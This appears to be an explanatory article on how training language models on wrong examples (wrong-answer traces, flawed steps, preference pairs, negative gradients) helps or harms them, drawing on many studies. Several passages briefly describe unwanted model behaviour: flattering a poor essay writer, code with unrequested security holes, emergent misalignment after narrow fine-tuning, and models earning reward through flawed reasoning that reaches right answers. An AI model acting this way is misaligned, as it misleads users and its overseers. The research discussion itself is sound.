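# Training language models on deliberately wrong examples: when it helps and when it harms

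## What a wrong example is and what training does with it

Training makes a large language model more likely to produce text like the examples it learns from, including their faults. Developers therefore usually filter wrong solutions, false answers and bad behaviour out of the data before training starts. Yet some models have improved after training on such material, and others have become worse in ways nobody intended. Much depends on how the training uses the wrong text.

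In a school problem, a baker makes 48 rolls, sells three quarters of them in the morning and sells 5 more after lunch. How many are left? Three quarters of 48 is 36, which leaves 12, and 12 − 5 = 7. Suppose a model gets the first two steps right, then writes 12 − 5 = 8 and answers 8. The model can learn quite different things from this slip, depending on how a developer uses the solution. The developer can throw it away, or add it to the training data as though it were correct. They can pair it with a correct solution and train the model to favour the correct one, or add a line after the slip that corrects it to 7. They can also make the slip the opening of the model's own answer and train the model to recover from there. Finally, they can put the heading "incorrect solution" above the text, or rewrite the prompt so that it asks for a solution with an arithmetic slip.

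### How training changes a model

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The model picks the next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses huge amounts of text. At each position, it raises the logit of the token that actually came next relative to the others.

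Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues in the same way on chosen examples, each with a prompt *x* and a response *y*. Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the response's token at position *t*, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for the rest. Setting $m_t$ to 0 is called loss masking. The model still conditions on a masked token but isn't trained to predict it. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, masks a wrong first answer and keeps the loss on the critique and revision that follow.

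Developers routinely use masking for reasons unrelated to errors. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that they normally mask the prompt so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. In a conversation with several turns, they can put loss on only the last reply or on every reply the model gave. If the model's first reply is wrong and the user points this out, putting loss on only the last reply makes the wrong reply just context for the better one, while putting loss on every reply trains the model to imitate the wrong reply too.

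Two other methods can lower probabilities as well as raise them. A preference pair consists of a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the most prominent method for training directly on such pairs, has one term that raises the probability of the better response and another that lowers the probability of the worse one. Lambert notes that the update is larger when the model currently ranks the two responses in the wrong order. An update that lowers the probability of a text is called a negative gradient.

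Reinforcement learning from checked answers needs no example solutions. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard setup, in which a match gets a reward of +1 and anything else gets −1. The method then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two solutions out of eight are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a solution gets that solution's weight, so the two good steps about the rolls get the same negative weight as the slip.

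### Four kinds of wrongness

Researchers studying mathematical reasoning mostly judge an example by its final answer. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) label traces, the written-out steps by which a model reaches an answer. They call a trace positive if its final answer matches the reference answer and negative if it doesn't. They also point out that traces of either kind can mix right and wrong steps.

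The solution that ends in 8 has **a wrong final answer but mostly sound steps**. This seems to be common. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, drew 10,000 wrong-answer traces from each of their two datasets and had two language models grade the intermediate steps. One model rated the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of traces, and the other in 82%. The researchers checked 200 of each model's grades by hand and found 3 mistakes by the first and 15 by the second.

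*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports a less reassuring result. In its diagnostic run, on a base model with minimal fine-tuning, errors early in a trace typically carried through to the end. Both findings can be true, partly because the number of wrong steps depends on how they are graded. Suppose a solution takes three quarters of 48 to be 38, then subtracts correctly to get 48 − 38 = 10 and 10 − 5 = 5. It has one wrong step if each line only has to follow from the previous one, but three if each line has to be true of the rolls. The models also differ, since the traces in Hou and colleagues' study came from a fairly capable reasoning model and from one that reinforcement learning had already improved. The 91% is best read as a figure for those models' mistakes under lenient grading.

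The reverse case is **a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer**. For example, a model might write that three quarters of 48 is 38, that 48 − 38 is 12, and that 12 − 5 is 7. The first two steps are wrong, but their errors cancel, so the final answer is right. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had people check solutions to grade-school word problems for such steps. Among solutions with the right final answer, 14.0% of those from the best earlier system contained a faulty step, compared with 3.4% of those from their own best system. Ding and colleagues used a language model to judge solutions to a different set of maths problems, and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the right-answer solutions from three models. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts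 such solutions into six types. One is the ["miracle step"](#), a crucial step or final answer that appears without intelligible reasoning leading to it.

**A false statement**, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney," is wrong on its own. It contains no reasoning, so it has no sound steps that might be worth keeping.

**Unwanted behaviour** may contain no error of fact or logic. For example, a model might write code that runs correctly but has a security hole the user didn't ask for, or flatter the writer of a poor essay. These examples are wrong only because the developer doesn't want the behaviour, so they can't be identified with an answer key. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of them can also make a model behave badly in a broad range of situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

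### What a final-answer check misses

According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), filters on model-written solutions often check only the final answer. Such a filter keeps a solution with two errors that cancel out and discards one with two sound steps and a single error. The paper also reports that researchers have largely ignored the rejected solutions because they assume that a wrong answer implies poor reasoning. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) object that this throws away a good deal of valid intermediate reasoning.

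The opposite mistake, accepting bad reasoning, is harder to fix. Uesato and colleagues remark that faulty traces are easy to filter out when they end in a wrong answer and much harder when they end in the right one. Their comparison of two models shows that a model's final-answer score is a poor guide to its reasoning. They trained one model to imitate human-written solutions and the other by repeatedly selecting its own solutions that reached the right answer. The models gave wrong final answers at nearly the same rate, 22.3% and 23.5%, but among solutions with right answers, 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's contained a faulty step. The human raters disagreed often enough to leave the size of that gap quite uncertain.

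More training against the same check does not fix the problem. When Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that came from flawed solutions stayed near 30%. Flawed and sound solutions both earn a reward of +1 if the answer is right, so training does not favour the sound ones. When they used a stronger model to detect the flawed solutions and gave those the negative reward, performance on competition problems ended up higher, but it improved more slowly at first. A weak model apparently benefits somewhat from right answers that it reached by bad reasoning, until it can produce properly reasoned ones.

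### Deliberate inclusion and residue

Flawed solutions that pass an answer check stay in the training data by accident. They are not marked as wrong, and the loss treats them like any other example. Lambert observes that models can recover from some noise in the SFT data if further training stages follow.

Deliberate inclusion means the developer knows which examples are wrong and uses them for a reason. Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 wrong-answer traces to about 39,000 correct ones because they wanted SFT to train on as many solutions as reinforcement learning does. They applied the loss to every full trace, including the wrong ones.

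Those 98,000 traces affect the update in the same way as residue, because the gradient depends on the text, the loss and the current state of the model, not on the developer's reasons for including them. But a developer who knows where the errors are can choose, for example, how many to include and whether to mask them, label them or pair them with something better. Nobody can make those choices with residue, because nobody knows which examples are wrong.

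### One step of imitation, by hand

Suppose a training example contains a wrong answer to which the model gives probability 0.3. The model gives 0.5 to the right answer and 0.2 to a third answer, and each answer is a single token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the standard result that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the model's probabilities minus the target, where the target is 1 for the answer in the example and 0 for the rest. Training moves against the gradient, so a step of size one changes each logit by the target minus the current probability.

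| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.28 |
| Wrong (in the example) | 0.3 | 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 | 0.56 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 0.15 |

We calculate the last column by multiplying each starting probability by e to the power of its logit change, which gives 0.303, 0.604 and 0.164, and dividing each result by their sum, 1.071. The right answer started as the most probable but is now about half as probable as the wrong one. Its logit also fell the most, because training lowers the logit of each answer not in the example in proportion to that answer's starting probability. Real training steps are much smaller but go in the same direction. Flipping the sign of the step would push the wrong answer down instead, but this causes other complications.

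This is the basic argument for filtering out wrong examples. Setlur and colleagues also reject plain SFT on wrong-answer solutions because it would encourage the model to make more errors.

In the toy example, one wrong example roughly cancels one right example. If the next example contains the right answer, another step of size one brings the probabilities to about 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13, close to where they started. A stray error therefore wastes a right example, but this does little harm if right examples are plentiful.

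In a real network, the logits cannot change independently because they all depend on the same weights. In Ren's example with handwritten digits, one training step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but barely changed it for an image of a 0. By the same logic, training on a wrong subtraction should damage other subtractions more than answers about history.

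Ren also trained a small network on artificial data with three classes and tracked its prediction for a mislabelled point. The prediction first moved towards the true class, because of the influence of the point's correctly labelled neighbours. Once the network had learned the neighbours, their influence faded and the prediction moved towards the wrong label. If large models behave similarly, residue does more harm the longer training continues on the same data.

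SFT trains a model on each token of a written solution, so it can reinforce correct steps as well as errors. This weakens the case for filtering, which treats an answer as a single unit. Training on the solution about the rolls makes the correct 36 and 12 more likely, along with the wrong 8. A model that could not yet work out three quarters of 48 might gain more from the first two steps than it loses from the third. A bare false statement has no correct steps to offset the error.

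### Four questions for any treatment

The effect of a wrong example on a model therefore depends on what is wrong with it, whether the loss raises or lowers the probability of the wrong part, which tokens the loss is computed on, and what, if anything, in the surrounding text marks the error. The solution that ends in 8 always has the same error, a wrong final answer after two sound steps, but the other three factors depend on how the example is used in training.

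| Use of the solution | Effect of the loss on the slip | Tokens that carry loss | What marks the slip in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added as though correct | Raises its probability | The whole solution | Nothing |
| Worse half of a preference pair | Lowers its probability relative to the better solution | Both solutions, in opposite directions | Nothing; only the pairing identifies it |
| Followed by a correction | Raises its probability, or has no direct effect if masked | The correction, and the slip unless masked | The correction |
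| Opening to recover from | Usually no direct effect | The continuation | Nothing, until the model recovers |
| Under the heading "incorrect solution" | Raises its probability under that heading | The solution | The heading |
| Requested in the prompt | Raises its probability under that request | The solution | The request |

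## Copying wrong solutions with no warning attached

The simplest way to use a wrong solution is to add it to the training data without marking it as wrong. Some researchers who did this got a worse model, as one would expect. Others got a model about as good as the one they trained on right solutions, and in one case a much better one. The results differ mostly because the researchers meant different things by "wrong."

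### Misleading steps in solutions that end correctly

Setlur and colleagues found a clear case of harm even though every solution they trained on had the right final answer. They first fine-tuned a base model on solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The fine-tuned model then wrote its own solutions to the same problems, and they trained a fresh copy of the base model on up to four per problem that reached the right answer. At first, the self-written solutions helped about as much as doubling the original data. But when they kept the problems fixed and raised the number of self-written solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, progress stalled, and the error rate rose again on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems.

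The researchers suspected that the cause was wrong or irrelevant steps that a check of the final answer had missed, so they added more of them. They had the fine-tuned model continue several times from a given step and picked out the steps from which it usually reached a wrong answer. They inserted these "spurious" steps between the steps of correct solutions. A model trained on the result did worse than the fine-tuned model that had written the solutions, and it often produced more spurious steps.

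Their explanation is **causal confusion**, a known problem in training by imitation. Suppose a solution to the problem about the rolls reads: "Three quarters of 48 is 36. 48 + 5 = 53. 48 − 36 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7." The second step is useless, and the solution recovers only because the third step doesn't use the 53. SFT raises the probability of the third step given everything before it, including the 53, so the model can learn to treat the useless step as part of what leads to the good one. The good step always follows in the training data, but on a new problem the model may write a useless step and then continue from its result.

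Setlur and colleagues chose these steps because they tended to derail the model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage ordinary faulty steps do at their usual frequency. The steps also weren't marked as mistakes, unlike the corrected mistakes in a later section. The researchers' remedy was preference training on single steps, which is discussed in the section on which wrong answers models learn the most from.

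### Incorrect traces that transferred better than correct ones

The most surprising result in the other direction comes from a paper that Tian and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026. They had Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, write solutions to problems from a large maths collection called OpenMathReasoning. They checked the final answers against the reference answers and built one set of about 3,600 correct solutions and another of about 3,600 incorrect ones. They fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama 3.1 model on the correct set, the incorrect set, or both, for 20 epochs (passes through the data). They repeated the experiment with about 8,700 solutions of each kind on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects.

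These are the average scores of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, in percent:

| Training traces | Maths | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| Maths, correct only | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Maths, incorrect only | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Maths, both | 52.7 | 65.6 | 55.2 |
| MMLU, correct only | 50.4 | 65.0 | 57.3 |
| MMLU, incorrect only | 54.1 | 62.2 | 58.0 |
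| MMLU, both | 50.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

After training on maths, the two models tie on maths, but the one trained only on wrong answers scores almost 15 points higher on general reasoning. The other four models show the same pattern, with gaps of 10 to 14 points. The maths scores are noisier. At 14 billion parameters, the model trained on correct traces scores 4.5 points higher on maths, but most of that gap comes from a 40-problem competition test on which the two models differ by five problems.

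The mixed set contains every correct trace, and the model trained on it still scores 65.6 on general reasoning. So if the correct traces do any damage, the incorrect ones can undo it. The incorrect traces either supply something the correct ones lack or prevent something from going wrong. A developer who never filtered this data would have got nearly all of the benefit.

The effect is much weaker in the MMLU experiment. Training on correct traces gives better results on general reasoning, which is now the subject of the training data, and training on incorrect traces gives better results on maths. The advantage of incorrect traces on maths averages only 2 points across all five models, and for the 14-billion-parameter model, correct traces do better. The main result to explain is therefore the large gap after training on maths.

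### The case for diversity, and GLOW

Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to diversity. They argue that correct solutions resemble one another, so a model soon fits their shared patterns, including shortcuts that work only on problems of that kind. Incorrect solutions, they argue, vary more. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the incorrect traces into nine types of error with 22 subtypes, and they suggest that whatever helps a model predict text across so many kinds of failure also transfers to new subjects.

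They support this with measurements from training and from the finished models. The loss on incorrect traces fell more slowly and smoothly, though it ended at a similar level. The models trained on them also had higher entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token *v* at position *t*. While reasoning in its own words, the model trained on incorrect traces had about 36% higher entropy than the other model. It wrote "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often and digits less often. It also had a higher pass@k on subjects outside the training data, for every *k* tested from 4 to 32. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

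From this they developed a training method called GLOW (gain-based loss weighting), which uses all the traces but gives more weight to the ones the model is slow to learn. If $\ell_i^{(t)}$ is the loss on example *i* in epoch *t*, its weight is

$$w_i^{(t)} = \alpha\left(1 - \sigma(\beta\,\Delta_i^{(t)})\right), \qquad \Delta_i^{(t)} = \ell_i^{(t-1)} - \ell_i^{(t)}$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α and β are settings. With α = 1 and β = 12, an example whose loss did not change since the last epoch gets a weight of 0.5. One whose loss fell by 0.1 gets 0.23, and one whose loss fell by 0.2 gets 0.08. In the first epoch every example has a weight of 1.

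For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths, GLOW beat plain training on the mixed set by 2.5 points on maths and 1.7 on general reasoning. Training with GLOW also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point, and the model then scored 76.5% on MMLU instead of 72.8%. These gains are useful but small next to the 14 points that came from leaving the incorrect traces in. They also don't show that the errors themselves help, because the formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is right. Early in training, the example with the highest weight was an incorrect trace up to about 80% of the time, but a correct solution to a hard problem would get a high weight for the same reason.

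The scores during training don't fit the shortcut explanation very well. If the model trained on correct maths traces were gradually overfitting, its scores on other subjects should fall. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it scored 30.3 after 5 epochs and 32.7 after 20. The model trained on incorrect traces went from 44.0 to 53.7 over the same period. Whatever held the first model back was already there at epoch 5 and didn't get worse afterwards. Overfitting could still have happened earlier, but then the slow, steady learning that Tian and colleagues emphasise isn't obviously what matters. Higher entropy doesn't settle the question either, since it might come simply from training on harder problems.

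### How many of the incorrect traces were wrong

The breakdown of errors raises a bigger problem for the diversity account. Gemini put 2,599 of the 3,660 incorrect maths traces under "Evaluation System". The prompt Tian and colleagues gave it, printed in an appendix, divides this category into two subtypes: either the reference answer is wrong, or the model's answer is correct but the program that compares answers failed to read it.

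So by their own classification, 71% of the "incorrect" maths traces contain no identified reasoning error, and only 1,061 do. Gemini classified 435 of these as misunderstandings, mostly of the problem or a concept, 195 as faulty logic, and just 27 as calculation errors. The proportions are roughly reversed in the MMLU set, where 2,024 of 8,697 traces fall under "Evaluation System" and the other 6,673 (77%) contain real errors.

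Gemini may have been too generous, and a wrong reference answer doesn't prove that the model's answer was right. Still, the advantage of incorrect traces was largest in the data with the fewest real errors. This is evidence against the idea that the model learned from the errors, though it is weak because there were only two datasets, on different subjects. It also weakens the claim about variety, at least for maths, because the largest group of "errors" isn't a kind of bad reasoning.

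One of the real errors shows how much correct work such a trace can contain. The problem graphs the distance a car has covered over five hours, and the second gridline on the vertical axis is marked 40 miles. The model takes each gridline to mean 40 miles, so it reads off 320 miles instead of 160 and gets an average speed of 64 miles per hour instead of 32. But it correctly works out that the graph is cumulative, adds up the hourly distances as a check, and divides by the right number of hours. A model that imitates this trace copies these correct steps as well as the misread axis.

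Grading errors explain why the "incorrect" traces did so little harm, but not why they worked better than the correct ones. If most of the "incorrect" traces were sound, the two sets should have been about equally good, so some other difference between them must explain the gap.

### Harder problems and longer traces

A model fails more often on hard problems, so a set of its failures will contain more hard problems than a set of its successes. Tian and colleagues matched the number of traces in the two sets, but not the problems.

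Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tested this in programming in *OpenCodeReasoning*. They took about 446,000 solutions to competition problems, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and ran them against test cases. They then trained separate copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the 151,000 solutions that passed, on an equal number that failed, and on the full set. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, the model trained on failed programs solved 52.3%, while the one trained on working programs solved 47.0%. On a second benchmark, CodeContests, the two differed by only 0.2 points. When the researchers looked into the result, they found that the failed programs came from harder problems.

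Training on the unfiltered set gave the best results on both benchmarks, including 54.1% on LiveCodeBench, but that set was three times as large. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that a wide range of problems mattered more than correct solutions, and dropped the filter. *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a dataset of simpler programming tasks. Choosing 500,000 examples by test results gave only marginally better models than choosing them at random, because the filter removed whole problems along with their failed solutions.

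The problem sets also differ in *Shape of Thought*, which trained small models on right and wrong solutions from a larger one. On GSM8K, the models trained on wrong solutions scored 1 or 2 points higher. But the larger model rarely failed there, so the wrong set covered only the 594 problems on which it had produced a wrong answer, while the correct set was a random 594 out of 6,913. For the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, the researchers aimed to take one right and one wrong solution to each problem, and the models trained on correct solutions scored higher, by 4 points for Gemma-2-2B. Training on wrong solutions gave better results only where they came from distinctly harder problems.

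Length is confounded with difficulty, since models write more when a problem is hard. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on 1,000 unfiltered traces gave 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, and 53.3% on HMMT, another competition. Training on only the 421 traces with correct answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. The paper attributes the difference to the reasoning patterns in the wrong traces. But the unfiltered set was more than twice as large, and the standard deviation of its trace lengths was about 36,000 tokens, against 8,000 for the filtered set. Filtering by answer had mostly removed the long attempts at hard problems. Tian and colleagues limited this effect by discarding traces of more than 8,192 tokens, though lengths can still differ below that limit.

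Harder problems don't always make better training data, however. Hou and colleagues compared training on correct solutions to all their maths problems with training on only the problems their model had solved during reinforcement learning. The smaller, easier set gave similar maths scores and better general reasoning. Difficulty probably explains much of the result for code, but on its own it is a weak explanation for a 15-point gap on general reasoning.

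### Answer format

The way benchmarks extract answers may explain more of the gap. Nearly half of the gap on general reasoning comes from MMLU-Pro, where the model trained on correct maths traces scored 32.7 and the one trained on incorrect traces scored 53.7. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so random guessing should score roughly 10%. But in Tian and colleagues' results, the untrained Llama model scores only 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, despite scoring 66.5% on MMLU. Lack of knowledge can't explain a score so far below chance, so the scoring program almost certainly failed to recognise the model's answers because they weren't in the required format.

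Hou and colleagues got a similar result after ordinary training on correct solutions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the same model as in the table above, on maths traces from a larger model. Its MMLU-Pro score fell from 9.2 to 1.1, while its score rose from 23.3 to 45.3 on a planning benchmark and from 10.9 to 42.1 on BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The model had probably stopped giving its MMLU-Pro answers in the expected form, because worse reasoning would be hard to reconcile with such large gains on the other two tests.

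A likely explanation is that correct maths traces nearly all end in a neat number or formula, because a program can only mark an answer as correct if it can parse it. A model trained on them for 20 epochs may then answer a multiple-choice question with a value instead of a letter. The incorrect set includes correct answers that the program couldn't parse, so its endings should be more varied, and a model trained on it may be less likely to default to one format. This would also explain why the mixed set did as well as the incorrect traces alone. It also fits the MMLU experiment, where both sets consist of answers to multiple-choice questions. There the incorrect traces lose their advantage on MMLU-Pro, scoring 45.8 against 53.2 for the correct traces.

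This remains a conjecture. A count of unreadable answers for each model would go a long way towards settling it.

### Right and wrong answers to the same problems

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) drew correct and incorrect solutions from the same problems. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones. They then trained several models on one set or the other for 3 epochs. Hard problems still contribute more solutions to the incorrect set, but the two sets match much more closely than in the earlier studies.

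Models trained on incorrect traces performed almost as well as models trained on correct ones, but the large advantage of incorrect traces did not reappear. On maths, the models trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B's maths average rose from 20.1 before training to 39.2 with correct traces and 38.0 with incorrect ones. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 50.6 with correct traces and 48.7 with incorrect ones.

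Tian and colleagues also report MMLU-Pro scores for the same base model, although they used different evaluation software and training settings. Their model scored 53.7 after training on incorrect traces and 32.7 after training on correct ones, whereas the scores in this study were 48.7 and 50.6. Only the 32.7 is far from the others, so it seems more likely that something went wrong with their correct-only model, whether in its reasoning or in the form of its answers, than that their other model learned something special from wrong answers.

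Yu and colleagues also tested their models on the training problems, where a model that had memorised the wrong answers should do badly. Instead, Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from about 13% to 34.6% after training on incorrect traces, and to 36.4% after training on correct ones. They also trained larger models only on problems those models could already solve, and the gains nearly matched those from a random selection. They conclude that this kind of training mostly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into long, orderly solutions, so it matters little if the final answer is wrong.

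Incorrect traces can therefore substitute for correct ones when correct ones are scarce. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on only 512 correct traces averaged 20.4% on maths, and adding five incorrect traces for each correct one raised this to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. The larger set also had six times as many examples per epoch, so some of the gain may come from more training. Hou and colleagues likewise found that general reasoning improved when they added incorrect traces to the correct ones. A separate run to rule out the effect of extra computation supported their conclusion about the amount of data.

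What Yu and colleagues mean by an incorrect trace is fairly mild. In their example, the problem is to multiply a chain of fractions,

$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}$$

The model uses the key idea, that each numerator cancels the next denominator, but it starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502. The researchers acknowledge that many of their incorrect traces are nearly correct, and that their conclusion applies to local errors rather than to reasoning that fails completely.

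### Structure and content

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested which faults matter by damaging good solutions in controlled ways. They started with 4,618 correct maths traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on different versions of the data, and averaged its scores on four maths benchmarks.

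| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 |
| 67% of steps replaced with steps from other traces | 52.0 |

Traces with wrong answers reduced the score by 3.2 points, a third of the gain from training. But most of that difference comes from three problems on the 30-problem AIME, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

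With 70% of the digits replaced at random, the training text is full of statements like "1 + 1 = 3", yet the model still improves, probably because the errors are spread evenly across nine wrong digits. Each replacement is a random digit from 0 to 9, so it is correct a tenth of the time. At any given position, the correct digit therefore appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each wrong digit with probability 0.07. Imitating this text makes the model less confident, but the correct digit is still about five times as likely as any other. When all the digits are random, each has a probability of 0.1, nothing favours the correct one, and performance collapses.

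Damaging the order of the reasoning has a different effect. Li and colleagues swapped in steps from other correct traces, which made sense on their own but had nothing to do with the problem. The resulting model referred to a "Case 2" when there had been no Case 1. When a model was trained on fully shuffled steps, more than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. These models wrote long answers full of the vocabulary of careful reasoning, but most did no better than the untrained model.

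This also helps explain Setlur and colleagues' result. Their inserted steps were misleading, whereas these were true, but both did harm. In both cases, the next step doesn't follow from the inserted ones. A model that imitates such text learns to write steps that it then fails to use. By contrast, a solution that gives three quarters of 48 as 38 and continues correctly from 38 contains a false statement, but each step still depends on the last.

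Li and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that structure matters and content doesn't. A model of this size could already do arithmetic before training and only needed to learn how to lay out a long solution. Wrong content should do more harm when the model has to learn the content itself.

### When the content is bad enough to matter

*Shape of Thought* tested this by training Gemma-2-2B on correct and wrong solutions mixed in different proportions. The wrong solutions came from a 27-billion-parameter model that was asked for completely flawed answers to competition problems, and they contained made-up formulas and false lemmas. Before training, Gemma-2-2B solved 12% of the test problems without worked examples in the prompt.

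| Training data | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 23% |
| Ordinary wrong-answer solutions | 19% |
| 25% completely flawed | 18% |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% |

Ordinary wrong answers did about as much damage as replacing a quarter of the correct solutions with nonsense. Training on only nonsense left the model worse than before training. A small manual check was consistent with these results. Six of ten ordinary wrong-answer solutions from the 27-billion-parameter model had only minor problems, while four of ten right-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed.

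In this study, training on wrong-answer solutions led to higher accuracy than training on correct solutions written by people, which gave 17%. That gap mainly reflects style. The human solutions were much less predictable to the model from the outset, and accuracy rose to 20% when a language model paraphrased them. Measuring how much wrongness itself lowers accuracy requires comparing right and wrong solutions from the same source.

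Replacing correct solutions with wrong ones lowers accuracy much more in the number game Countdown, where the player must reach a target using each given number once. For example, the player can make 24 from 2, 3 and 4 by multiplying them. Three small models scored 34% to 38% after training on correct solutions but only 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones. Before training they scored 0% without examples in the prompt, so they learned something even from wrong solutions, perhaps the rules and the layout. But a failed attempt at Countdown seldom contains much worth copying, since success depends on finding the exact combination.

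Models can also learn to carry an error forward when their examples all do this. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to follow a student's flawed reasoning to its conclusion without correcting it. The model reached the student's own wrong answer 70.2% of the time, more often than any model that was only prompted to do so.

This suggests that the results differ because imitation picks up whatever is consistent across the data. In the cases where imitation helped, "wrong" mostly meant that a competent model had missed the reference answer, often on a hard problem and sometimes through no fault of its own. The mistakes varied from one trace to the next, but the traces shared an orderly method. In the harmful cases, the examples shared the fault itself, whether that was a useless step before a good one, a jumbled order or a habit of inventing formulas.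 This is also why code that works but always has a security hole, discussed in a later section, can be so much worse to train on than code that fails its tests.

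## Losses that make wrong answers less likely

A developer can train on a wrong answer without teaching the model to repeat it by reversing the sign of the gradient, which makes that answer less likely. But probabilities add up to 1, so the probability removed from the wrong answer goes to other answers, and the loss doesn't guarantee that it goes to the right one.

### Where the freed probability goes

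In the earlier three-answer example, a negative step against the wrong answer reverses the signs of the logit changes, which become +0.5, −0.7 and +0.2. The table shows the result, along with the effect of the same kind of step on a model that strongly favours a different wrong answer.

| Starting point | Right answer | Penalised wrong answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model favours the right answer | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.30 → 0.12 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
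| Model favours another wrong answer | 0.05 → 0.036 | 0.30 → 0.10 | 0.65 → 0.86 |

A training step that penalises a wrong answer raises the logit of each other answer in proportion to its current probability, so it strengthens whichever of them the model already favours. If that is the right answer, it gets nearly all of the probability taken from the penalised one. But if the model favours another wrong answer, the right answer can lose probability too. With three possible answers, for example, the right answer loses probability even though its logit rises by 0.05, because the other wrong answer's logit rises by 0.65.

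For small steps, an unpenalised answer with probability $p_i$ gains only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_{\text{penalised}}$$

The right-hand side is 0.08 for the model that favours the right answer, so both unpenalised answers gain probability. For the other model it is about 0.22, so the right answer loses probability because it starts at only 0.05.

Ren calls this the squeezing effect and proves that the most probable unpenalised answer always gains probability. The effect is stronger when the penalised answer is already rare. Penalising a common mistake is safer. If the step had penalised the answer with probability 0.65 instead, the right answer's probability would have risen from 0.050 to 0.057.

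### Penalising probability or log-probability

The example penalises the logarithm of the wrong answer's probability, which is the exact reverse of SFT. A loss can also penalise the probability itself. If $p$ is the probability of the wrong answer and $p_v$ that of any other answer, a step of size one changes the logits as follows:

$$\text{penalising } \log p:\quad \Delta z_{\text{wrong}} = -(1-p), \qquad \Delta z_v = p_v$$

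$$\text{penalising } p:\quad \Delta z_{\text{wrong}} = -p(1-p), \qquad \Delta z_v = p\,p_v$$

Penalising $p$ and penalising $\log p$ push the model in the same direction, but the push from penalising $p$ is $p$ times as strong, so it fades as the wrong answer becomes unlikely. With $\log p$, the push on the wrong answer's logit grows towards its maximum of 1 as $p$ approaches 0, because $\log p$ has no lower bound.

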